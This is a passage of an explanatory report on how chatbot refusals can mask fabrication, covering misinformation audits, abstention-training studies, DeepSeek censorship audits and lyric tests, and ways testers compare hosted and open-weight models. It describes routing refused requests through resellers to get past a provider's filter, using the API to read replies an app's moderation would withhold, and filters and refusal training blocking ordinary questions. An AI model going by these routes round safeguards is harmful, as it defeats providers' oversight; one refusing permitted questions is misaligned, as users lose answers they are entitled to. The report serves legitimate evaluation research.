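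Of every hundred prompts, the chatbots used to answer 69 and decline 31. If they handled the 69 exactly as before, they must have given false replies to 17 of the 31. That is 55%, about twice the error rate on the 69. On this reading, the chatbots refused the hardest questions in 2024, and anyone who judged them by their answers overestimated their reliability. The Decoder quotes NewsGuard's similar view that the early strategy of refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

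But a lot else changed that year. The chatbots gained web search, and NewsGuard faults them for treating unreliable sites as credible, some of them run by Russian propagandists. A chatbot that repeats a false story from such a site misleads its user without making anything up, so these audits measure something broader than fabrication. They are evidence that refusals can hide errors, but only indirect evidence about invented birthdays.

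The results for individual chatbots also fit the theory badly. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals that could have hidden errors, yet it repeated 47% of the claims a year later. Perplexity alone accounts for more than a quarter of the rise in the average. Claude's rate was 10% in both years, so if it had been declining some prompts in 2024, answering them did not raise its total of false replies.

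The claims also change every month, and with them the difficulty of the test. In NewsGuard's *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), the company attributes that month's better results to false claims that were unusually prominent and widely debunked. It suggests in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) that a quiet month for breaking news may explain another good result. For June 2025, by contrast, NewsGuard (2025) describes false stories spreading faster than reliable reporting. The last two columns here follow from its figures:

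| Audit | False | No answer | Debunked | False among answered | Possible false share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 30–59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% | 18–49% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% | 18–38% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% | 40–62% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% | 20–25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

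Whether the error rate rises or falls depends on the starting month. The first audit, NewsGuard's *July 2024 -- Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), found 90 false replies among 212 answers, so a comparison that starts one month earlier shows the error rate on answered prompts falling from 42% to 35%. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) has the worst result of the six, when the chatbots still declined more than a fifth of the prompts. Between July and August 2025, the false share rose by 15 points while non-answers fell by only five, so at least ten of those points had some other cause.

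Swings like these are unsurprising. The first audit collected 300 replies, or 30 per chatbot. At three prompts per claim, that covers only about ten claims. If two or three of them are hard to check, most of the chatbots may fail on the same ones. Outsiders can't fix this by rerunning an old audit. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* points out that debunks appear online after a claim spreads, and the chatbots then cite them.

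NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells data for training and safeguarding AI models. Its *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) says in the headline that the "average fail rate doubles", but also reports that a broader fail rate, which counts non-answers as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Both figures are correct. In August 2025, users got 17 more false replies and 14 more debunks per hundred prompts than a year earlier. Someone who thinks a false answer does much more damage than no answer will prefer the chatbots of 2024.

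The error rate has since fallen somewhat, to just over 28% for 11 chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). Testers should also ask nearby questions in the same language as the refused one, because the language can affect the answer. NPR describes a study in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English.

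The most encouraging recent result is from July 2026, when NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they failed less often than ordinary search results did. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The test included no malicious prompts, so its failure rate can't be compared directly with the rates from NewsGuard's own tests. But it shows that chatbots can answer questions they would once have declined and mostly get them right.

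### Training a model to decline

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of refusals from everything else that changes in a year, which audits of commercial chatbots can't do. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to decline questions they had answered wrongly, then tested whether the training carried over to new questions. Because the researchers were teaching abstention rather than enforcing a policy, the models had the best chance of learning when to decline.

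The researchers first had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". It got 3,506 right. They sorted the rest into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measuring how much the model's predictions shifted:

- **Associated fabrications** (1,406) depend heavily on the name. A model may answer that Obama was born in Chicago because the two words often occur together in its training data.
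- **Unassociated fabrications** (7,381) depend on it much less. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model may answer Portland, as it might for almost anyone.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers took 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated fabrications and replaced each wrong answer with one of ten stock refusals. They trained the model on these and on 1,000 questions with its original correct answers, then tested it on 200 new questions of each type. It declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated fabrications but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it used to get right.

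The training worked well on questions like the one about Brenda Johnston, but it didn't work on questions like the one about Obama's birthplace. The model was no more likely to decline a question it would get wrong through a false association than one it would get right. Training on associated fabrications instead hardly helped. The resulting model declined 33% of new questions of the same type and 23.5% of the unassociated type.

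Associated fabrications are mostly about familiar subjects. When questions were about the least-known subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, 94% of answers were unassociated fabrications and 1% were associated fabrications. For the best-known subjects, 34% were unassociated fabrications, 14% were associated fabrications, and 52% were right. If the refusal rates from the first version held at every level of fame, the training would stop about 81% of fabrications about the least-known subjects and 66% of those about the best-known. It would also suppress about 15 right answers per 100 questions about the best-known subjects.

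Some of a tester's nearby questions should therefore concern well-known people or places with a tempting wrong answer. Questions about village footbridges and private lives will mostly catch unassociated fabrications, which training removes most easily. A model could pass that test and still give a famous scientist's birthplace as the city where she did her best-known work. Repeating the questions about well-known subjects is less useful, because a model with a strong association tends to give the same wrong answer each time, and Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods struggled with such errors.

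Access to the model's internals gives only limited help. The researchers trained classifiers to spot fabrications from Llama's internal activity and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scored 0.93 on unassociated fabrications and 0.69 on associated ones. The classifiers mainly detected whether the model was recalling something about the subject, which it does for both the true and the false sentence about Obama.

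The percentages come from models with seven or eight billion weights completing short sentences. Large commercial models have far more elaborate training, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Does a policy refusal show that the model recognized its ignorance?

Son and colleagues found that the internal signals for policy refusals and abstentions overlap. This gives some support to an argument a company might make, that a model which has learned to decline questions about private people has also learned something about the limits of its knowledge. But the researchers' later experiments show that the overlap is lopsided.

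Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers to use a model's internal activity to distinguish questions it should decline from nearly identical questions it could answer. Classifiers trained on policy questions also classified 80–86% of the knowledge questions correctly. Those trained on knowledge questions classified only 58–63% of the policy questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

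In the researchers' account, a general signal to decline forms first, and the grounds for declining take shape only in the last layers. When they translated the signals into words, the shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the part specific to policy refusals favoured "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". A policy refusal, such as one on privacy grounds, can therefore contain the general signal to decline without the signals that mark missing knowledge, so it is not evidence that the model detected that it lacked the answer.

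Training a model to follow a privacy rule could still make it abstain more on other questions, because the first stage is shared. The nearby-question test would detect this, since the model would also abstain more on questions about footbridges.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, add ambiguous questions as a third case. They used pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. Ambiguity, missing knowledge and conflict with human values each had its own direction inside the model, and the three directions shared a component. This gives testers a reason to avoid ambiguous questions like "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" A model may decline to answer because it is unclear which film the asker means, and the reply would look like ignorance.

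The two kinds of refusal are also linked in practice. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that changing a model's tendency to abstain can weaken its safety refusals.

### When a refusal really does replace a fabrication

Some models do fabricate less because they have become better at declining to answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini appears to be one of them, but comparing it with o4-mini gives only a rough idea of whether it declined the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. A recent experiment checked this directly.

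*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that ordinary training encourages guessing. Developers teach a model to hold a conversation by having it imitate good replies, some of which contain facts the model never learned. The model then learns to state details confidently whether or not it knows them.

The researchers removed those facts from 3,468 example conversations. For each factual claim, a second model wrote five questions, and the untrained Qwen 3 4B answered each one twice. The researchers kept the claim if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. They kept about 79% of the claims. If too little remained for a useful reply, they turned the example into a refusal.

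They then asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages:

| | Standard training | Training on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that Wikipedia supported | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Supported share of claims | 36% | 56% |

Almost all of the model's refusals replaced biographies that the standard version had fabricated. Based on the table, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000.

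The model also made half as many true claims, and 44% of the claims in the biographies it still wrote lacked support. Its score on a standard measure of factual accuracy rose from 34 to 76, but that measure counts every refusal as a perfectly accurate biography. Becker and colleagues say the gain reflects a more cautious model, not one that writes better biographies at the same coverage.

This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues better than it first appears, because a model can learn to stay silent about people it hardly knows and still make mistakes about those it knows a little. The caution also appears outside the laboratory. Alibaba's own released version of Qwen 3 4B declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies, and 60.5% of the claims in the rest had support.

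Unlike a privacy rule, these refusals depend on what the model knows. The same model was asked about 500 people, places and other things, about half of which had no Wikipedia page. It declined to answer for 55 of them, compared with two after standard training. A privacy rule has no reason to apply to places, so more refusals about places are a sign that the model itself has changed.

A company can also remove a false answer without changing the model, and sometimes it should. In the NPR test, Bing's AI summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed to debunk the false story most of the time. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, those questions no longer produced a summary. Google, by contrast, said it had updated some of its responses. Bing's users are better off with a page of links than with a summary that repeats propaganda, but without the summaries,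 testers can't tell whether Bing would now handle a similar story correctly. To find out, they would have to ask Bing about other false stories from the same months.

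## Comparing hosted and open-weight models

Similar questions give only indirect evidence of how a chatbot would answer a question it refuses. Sometimes a tester can ask the refused question of a model that will answer it. The more closely that model resembles the one that refused, the stronger the evidence.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different routes | The model | Whether the service causes the refusal, and what the model makes up without it |
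| Same service, filter on and off | The model and most of the software around it | Which replies the filter blocks, and what they contained |
| Models of one family | The maker and part of the training | That a relative of the model fabricates on such questions |
| Unrelated models | Only the questions | That the questions can produce fabrication in some model |

Switching from a hosted model to downloaded weights is a better test than changing the hosted model's filter setting, because testers can run the weights on their own computers and know exactly what is running. If they change the filter setting, they have to trust the company's description of it.

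A stranger's home address is just as private whether it comes from a hosted model or a downloaded one, so testers should ask only about themselves or about facts that can't hurt anyone.

### The same weights through different routes

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports, such as what a company's total revenue was. One was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi refused 20 of the questions as "high risk" when they were sent through Moonshot's API. Spörer then sent the same requests through NanoGPT, a reseller that passed them to Moonshot's servers, and Kimi answered all 20.

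Eight of the refused questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Four were about a state-owned bank, and two were about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. The other six were about Nintendo, whose report has no politically sensitive content, so the filter seems to have blocked them by mistake.

Since the requests were identical and went to the same company's servers, a gap in Kimi's knowledge can't explain the refusals. The likely cause is a filter on Moonshot's API. One weakness in the comparison is that the rerouted questions were ones Kimi had already refused. If refusals were random, most of these questions would have gone through on a second attempt by any route. But Moonshot's API refused only 0.7% of all questions, and random failures would be unlikely to hit one company eight times and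 another six. Asking the 20 questions again through Moonshot's API would settle whether the refusals were random.

The result does not measure fabrication from memory, because each question came with extracts from the annual report. A tester would have to leave out the extracts to measure it.

It does show that a refusal count depends on both the model and the route used to reach it. Three other Chinese models, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and ERNIE 5.1, refused nothing, but Spörer reached all three through resellers, so they may still refuse when reached through their makers' own APIs.

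Using a reseller doesn't always avoid the filter. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models through OpenRouter, the reseller that Spörer used for Qwen3-Max. This time Qwen3-Max returned errors on several questions, including "When is Taiwan's National Day?" Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, acknowledges that testing only cloud services can't fully separate what a company trained into a model from what its service adds.

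### Are they really the same weights?

Two hosts that offer a model under the same name may not be running the same thing. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared the output of four Llama models on nine commercial hosts with the output of the original weights. Some hosts' output was further from the original than a different model's would have been. Hosts may, for example, compress a model to save money or get a setting wrong.

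*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts put different safety software around the same open-weight model, and concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) refers to measurements showing that some resellers silently switched customers to weaker models. If that happened during a test, the tester would attribute the substitute's fabrications to the wrong model.

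Even an honest host affects the results. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that hosts choose their own temperature and default hidden instructions, usually without documenting them.

Testers who run the weights themselves avoid most of these problems, but they can easily set a model up badly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, guarded against this when it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud computers it had set up itself, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

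A smaller test can follow the same approach:

1. Run the downloaded weights, or use a host that states the exact version and settings.
2. Match the version, temperature and instructions of the maker's service as far as possible, with web search off on both routes.
3. Include questions that the maker's service answers as well as ones it refuses.
4. Ask every question several times on each route.

If the hosted chatbot and the open-weight model give similar answers to the questions they both answer, the open-weight model's replies to the questions the chatbot refused are good evidence of what the chatbot would have said. If their answers differ a lot, the tester is probably comparing two different models.

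### What DeepSeek trained in and what its service adds

Downloading a model doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a well-studied example because outsiders can compare its website, its API and its downloadable weights. Audits of R1 cover Chinese politics rather than birthdays or lyrics, but they show how to distinguish refusals learned in training from those added by the hosted service.

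*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these prompts, it skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock statement favourable to China (97.3%) or an open refusal (2.7%). The downloadable model does this too, even when run without DeepSeek's own service, so the behaviour must come from the weights.

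R1 failed on all 10,030 prompts because the researchers kept only the ones it failed on, so they also asked it 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 gave a stock statement or a refusal to every question on 66 of the topics, and to more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. When they translated the original prompts, R1 failed on 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

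A tester who counted only open refusals would miss nearly all of this. In the stock statements, the model repeats claims it learned rather than making them up, so they are not fabrications either and need their own label in the results.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found signs that DeepSeek's hosted service adds its own filtering. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's official API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that had appeared in articles censored in China. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing.

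The DeepSeek refusals in Spörer's test almost certainly came from a single filter in front of the models. Three different models returned the same error message for the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, and models with different training would be unlikely to refuse exactly the same five.

For another 72 topics, R1's visible reasoning discussed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's words. Training could have caused this, or a filter could have replaced the answer. Running the same prompts on the downloaded weights would help show which explanation is right.

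Qiu and colleagues found no off-topic answers among 20 ordinary topics, but that is a small sample. If R1 gave such answers on ordinary topics 11% of the time, as it did on sensitive ones, a test of 20 topics would still find none about one time in ten.

The two audits seem to disagree, since Naseh and colleagues found that R1 failed on nearly everything sensitive, while Qiu and colleagues found problems with about 13% of topics. The audits probably counted different things. For example, a stock statement about Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so it could pass a test that looks for the topic's words. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the higher figure came from smaller versions of R1 with stricter moderation. This can't be right, because Naseh and colleagues got their main results from R1 itself, and the smaller versions hardly ever refused.

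DeepSeek's website may add another layer of filtering. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) describes DeepSeek answering questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan elsewhere but refusing the same prompts on its own website. But Dai and colleagues found in informal trials that the API behaved just like the website. The filter may have changed between the two tests, so testers should check the website and the API on the same day.

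Some developers have published altered versions of R1 that refuse less. These are poor substitutes for the original because the alteration changes the model whose fabrications the tester wants to measure. They also keep some of R1's training, and China Media Project notes that they still repeat official claims about Taiwan.

Other open-weight models have similar training. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with an average of about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. This measures political slant, not refusals, but it suggests that Moonshot's models can have political training as well as a filter in front of them. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, says that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove this kind of guidance.

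### The same service with its filter on and off

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), R1's refusals come partly from training and partly from filters. The paper adds that outsiders can't tell the two apart in a model whose weights are private. However, they can partly do so if the company lets customers change the filter.

Google's API allows this for Gemini, and Noels and colleagues used this option in their study of political figures. They asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 people, in up to six languages. By their count, the 156,486 replies included roughly 13,800 hallucinations (8.8%) and 5,200 refusals (3.3%), even though everyone on the list had a Wikipedia article in all six languages.

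The hallucination and refusal labels are both loose. The judging model only had to decide whether a reply was vaguely about the right person, and its instructions said that years and places did not need to match. A biography with an invented birth year would have passed, while a correct description of someone else with the same name would have counted as a hallucination. The judge also marked one reply that most people would call helpful as a refusal, because it explained that there were two famous men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

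The researchers ran all the prompts on Gemini with every adjustable filter off, then again with the filters at Google's default setting. Gemini refused more often with the default filters, and far more of its refusals were error messages. It refused most often on prompts about people from the United States and other developed countries.

The model version also changed, from Gemini Exp 1114 without filters to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 with them. The error messages point to the filter, but it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from each change. The researchers call the filtered version "Gemini (UI)", short for user interface, but they imitated the app's settings through the API and did not test the app itself.

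Their public data could still be used to check how often the unfiltered version of Gemini described the wrong person when asked about people Gemini had refused to describe with the default filters. If that rate were well above the unfiltered version's average, the filters would probably have been hiding a disproportionate share of fabrications. The result would be approximate because the two tests used different versions of Gemini.

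A cleaner test would run one dated version of a model at two filter settings. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of chatbots as advisers, shows that outsiders can run half of this test. It used dated versions of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with the content filter at its minimum so that the results would reflect the models and not the products built on them. It warns that consumer apps may behave differently. Repeating the same prompts with Azure's default filter would complete the comparison.

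Users can't turn off the ChatGPT app's filter, but Dai and colleagues found a way to approximate its effect. OpenAI's API offers both its GPT models and a moderation tool that flags unacceptable text. In their account, app users see a reply only if the model writes one and the moderation tool doesn't flag it. A tester can use the API to record the two steps separately and read replies that the app would have withheld. This works only if the app uses the same filter as the public tool. The method would have missed the 2024 filter on names, for example, because that filter did not affect the API.

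### Models of one family

Few people can run the full R1, so many will be tempted to use one of the six smaller versions DeepSeek released with it, the smallest of which has 1.5 billion weights. DeepSeek made these versions by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, a method called distillation.

Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had failed on. The distilled models responded to between 0.15% and 0.30% of these prompts with stock statements or refusals. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, responded to 12.9% with stock statements and refused 0.5%.

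The researchers picked questions that R1 had failed, which exaggerates these differences because any other model would probably do better on them. But R1 also failed on most of the fresh questions, so the selection probably doesn't explain all of the differences. Someone who ran a distilled version at home could easily conclude that R1 answers political questions freely.

Fabrication may differ just as much between related models. A Llama model distilled from R1 probably gets most of its knowledge of obscure people from Llama's original training, so what it makes up about a village baker is poor evidence of what R1 would make up.

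In Monperrus's test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b made more false statements about him than any other model, while the company's hosted model, GPT-5, made none. Testing the open model to find out what the hosted one makes up would therefore have given the wrong answer. The same is true of Google's models if Senator Blackburn is right that Gemini did not repeat the accusation Gemma invented.

Comparing models within a family is more useful for spotting trends. If the large and small open models in a family all invent dates for footbridges, then increasing model size has not stopped the fabrication, and the family's hosted model is worth testing on similar questions.

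### Unrelated models and song lyrics

In the four-language lyrics test mentioned earlier, *Beyond English* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for the words of about 50 popular songs in each of English, Chinese, Korean and French. The study made every request in all four languages, with the temperature set to zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 were hosted, and the other three had open weights.

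The ranges in this table show how each model's refusals varied with the language of the request:

| Model | English songs refused | Chinese songs refused | Korean songs refused | French songs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 96–100% | 28–100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90–100% | 14–96% | 20–94% | 54–90% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 12–26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
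| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 2–40% | 0–2% | 40–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 0–2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0% |

The researchers measured fabrication in three of the models. They gave GPT-4o the real lyrics and asked it what share of the lines in each reply were not in the song:

| Model | English lines invented | Chinese lines invented | Korean lines invented | French lines invented |
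|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22% | 75% | 97% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 23% | 35% | 86% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 27% | 89% | 79% | 76% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two models that refused almost everything, are missing from the fabrication table. GPT-4o refused every request, so it produced no lyrics to check, and its only part in this measurement was to grade the others. A reader who saw only the second table might think that fabricated lyrics were a problem for Llama, Gemini and GPT-3.5 alone. (The two Mistral models are missing as well, although they hardly ever refused.)

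Hosted models can also fabricate, and open-weight models can refuse. Gemini 2.0, a hosted model, seldom refused and invented 86% of its Korean lines, while Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, refused up to half of the French songs. Some of Llama's refusals may have been abstentions, because the study counts any reply that declines to give lyrics as a refusal, whatever the reason.

When Chen and colleagues asked Claude for Korean songs, it refused 96–100% of the time if the prompt was in English, Korean or French, but only 28% of the time if it was in Chinese. It must therefore have written something for about 36 of the 50 songs when prompted in Chinese.

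The average overlap with the real lyrics hardly changed, and the longest passage that any reply shared with the real song was still five tokens, a few words at most. If Claude had known the songs, its replies should now have matched much more closely, so the researchers conclude that it was making the lyrics up. They are probably right, but they did not check Claude's lines one by one, as they did for the other three models, and some replies could have been descriptions of the songs.

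This part of the study compares one model with itself, so it is better evidence than any comparison between Claude and Llama. It suggests that Claude's refusals of requests in the other three languages were also hiding fabrication, at least for Korean songs. This may not hold for English songs, because all three models in the fabrication table did far better on those than on Korean ones.

We can't estimate GPT-4o's fabrication rate from unrelated models. On English songs, the three measured models invented between 22% and 27% of their lines. That narrow range is weak evidence that the models agree, because the 22% comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which answered only about ten of the 200 requests for English songs. On Chinese songs, the rates ranged from 35% to 89%, and GPT-4o's could have fallen anywhere in that range or outside it.

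The study was about copyright and fairly notes that invented lyrics don't infringe it. For a user who wants the real words, though, a made-up verse is worse than a refusal. All seven models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026.

### When an open-weight model can stand in

An open-weight model is a good stand-in for a hosted one when both have the same weights. A tester can download Kimi K2.6's weights and find out what the model makes up, even on questions that Moonshot's API refuses. For GPT, Claude and Gemini models whose weights are private, the tester has to use a different model, and several differences between the two can make the comparison unreliable.

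A smaller model can memorize fewer rare facts, so it has more gaps to fill with guesses. The largest open models are hard to run at home. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. People who run a small or heavily compressed version instead will probably see more fabrication than they would from a large hosted model.

Two models of the same size can behave very differently depending on their later training. With standard training, Becker and colleagues' Qwen 3 4B declined almost no requests for biographies, while Alibaba's own version declined nearly half. Testing an open-weight model that guesses freely therefore can't show what a carefully trained hosted model would do.

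A chatbot app may use search to look up an answer that a downloaded model has to recall, so a fair comparison uses the hosted model's API with search turned off.

An app may give its model hidden instructions to admit when it is unsure, and a downloaded copy starts without them. Testing the downloaded copy could then make the app look worse than it is, even if both use the same model. If the company publishes its instructions, the tester should give them to the downloaded copy too.

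Recent estimates put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading hosted ones. CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, although the gap was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the overall gap has stayed between four and eight months, the best open models in December 2026 are about as capable as hosted models released between April and August.

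However, models with similar ability can fabricate at very different rates. In Spörer's test, Kimi K2.6 answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Mistral 3 answered 81.3%, but Kimi's hallucination rate was 0.13% and Mistral's was 13.0%. A tester who used Mistral 3 as a stand-in for Kimi because of their similar accuracy would have overestimated Kimi's hallucination rate a hundredfold.

Models also differ in which facts they know. *KBF* (2026) tries to identify models by where their knowledge runs out. If that works, two models that fabricate equally often will still tend to fabricate answers to different questions.

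### Checking a stand-in before using it

A tester can check a stand-in by asking both models a set of questions that the hosted one does answer. Comparing their total errors is not enough, because the errors may fall on different questions. Suppose each model gets 40 out of 100 permitted questions wrong:

| | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 16 | 34 |
| Only the open model wrong | 24 | 6 |
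| Only the hosted model wrong | 24 | 6 |
| Neither wrong | 36 | 54 |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, the hosted model is wrong 40% of the time whether or not the open model is, so a tester learns nothing about the hosted model's answer to a refused question from the open model's answer. If the errors are mostly shared, the hosted model is wrong on 34 of the 40 questions the open model gets wrong (85%) and on 6 of the other 60 (10%).

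Suppose the hosted model refuses 50 other questions and the open model gets 30 of them wrong. With mostly shared errors, the tester would expect the hosted model to get about 30 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.10 = 27.5 wrong, or 55%. With unrelated errors, the best estimate stays at 40%, because the open model's results don't improve it.

The 55% estimate assumes that the two models are as similar on refused subjects as they are on permitted ones. This could easily be false, for the same reason that a model's answers about footbridges can be a poor guide to its answers about birthdays. If the hosted model was trained to be careful about people and the open-weight model was not, the tester would overestimate how much fabrication the hosted model's refusals hide. Questions about long-dead people are a useful check on this assumption too.

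## Who can still check, and what developers could disclose

A stand-in model can only suggest what the hosted model would have answered. The developer could get the real answer at any time, and some outsiders can get closer to it than others.

| Who | What they can test | What they can publish | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users | Questions the app still answers, and the wording of its refusals | Whatever the law allows, including screenshots | The company, by blocking the subject, changing the model or closing the account |
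| API users | The same questions without the app's own filters or web search, many times over | The same, with full logs | The company, by suspending the account or retiring the model |
| People who run open weights | Everything except what training blocks | The same, with everything others need to repeat the test | Almost nobody, once they have the weights |
| Evaluators inside the company | Agreed parts of unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Their conclusions, after the company has removed confidential material | The company, through the scope, length and redaction terms of the agreement |

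API users and people who run open weights can avoid some filters, but not a refusal that the model learned in training. An evaluator inside the company might be able to question a version without that training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company has outside evaluators test versions with and without "harmlessness training".

Outsiders are generally freer to publish than insiders. An app user can post a screenshot without asking anyone, while an insider's report goes through the company first. But repeating an invented accusation can defame the victim again, even in an article about chatbot errors. It is safer to describe the accusation in general terms and to ask the person before naming them.

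### What ordinary users have found

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) argued that formal audits miss some problems that appear only when people use a system in daily life. Ordinary users can find these problems without knowing how the system works, because they know what the output should have been.

In September 2020, for example, users noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping of image previews seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. They made test pictures, such as a tall image with Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview kept showing McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for bias before launch and found none. When its researchers tested it again on many more photographs, they found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Twitter then stopped cropping most pictures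 on phones.

The users were right that there was a bias, but nobody could have guessed its size from the McConnell picture. Similarly, lay testers can find a kind of chatbot fabrication that the developer missed, but someone else usually has to measure how common it is.

Later researchers tried to give lay people better tools. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective, software that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated some comments, and a program used those ratings to predict where that person would disagree with Perspective on a much larger set of comments. The participants found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention, such as veiled hate speech that Perspective missed.

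All of these audits depended on seeing the output. Twitter's users could compare thousands of previews because the software cropped every picture it received. If it had declined to crop pictures of people, they would have had nothing to compare, although declining would also have ended the unfair treatment they complained about.

### Do professional benchmarks make lay checks unnecessary?

Professionals can now measure fabrication far more precisely than any lay tester. The current version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark, released in October 2026, asks each model 3,000 questions under the same conditions (the original version had 6,000). If a model answered all 3,000 without fabricating, its true fabrication rate on such questions would be below about 0.1% (3/3,000). Ten answers without fabrication would only show that the rate is below 26%. Professionals also fix their questions in advance,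 so they can't pick out the funniest failures. Benchmarks are clearly better for ranking models or following one developer's progress.

Defenders of lay checks reply that benchmarks miss private people, local facts and small languages. They are right about private people, because a public benchmark can't include someone's spouse or birthday without publishing it. But if a chatbot refuses every question about private people, users never see what it would have invented about them. This gap in benchmarks matters mainly where the refusal doesn't apply, such as in another company's product built on the same API, or where the model guesses in the same way about other subjects.

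The point about local facts is weaker because researchers have reasonable substitutes. They can't grade an answer about a village bakery if no record of the bakery exists, but they can ask about obscure database entries or places they have made up. A resident may still notice a mistake that no researcher would think to look for.

Language is the best of the three arguments. In the lyrics study, the three models whose lines the researchers checked did far worse on Korean songs than on English ones, even though Korean is widely spoken. An English benchmark would have missed most of the problem. Anthropic does test its models in many languages, using GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE, but these are multiple-choice tests, which don't measure what a model makes up in its own words. Specialists can write better tests, as Hosseini and colleagues did for Persian idioms, but they need native speakers.

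Benchmarks and checks by laypeople work best together. The study of 1,000 films began with one odd question about *Good Will Hunting*, and the researchers might not have thought to run the study without it.

### The risks of testing from outside

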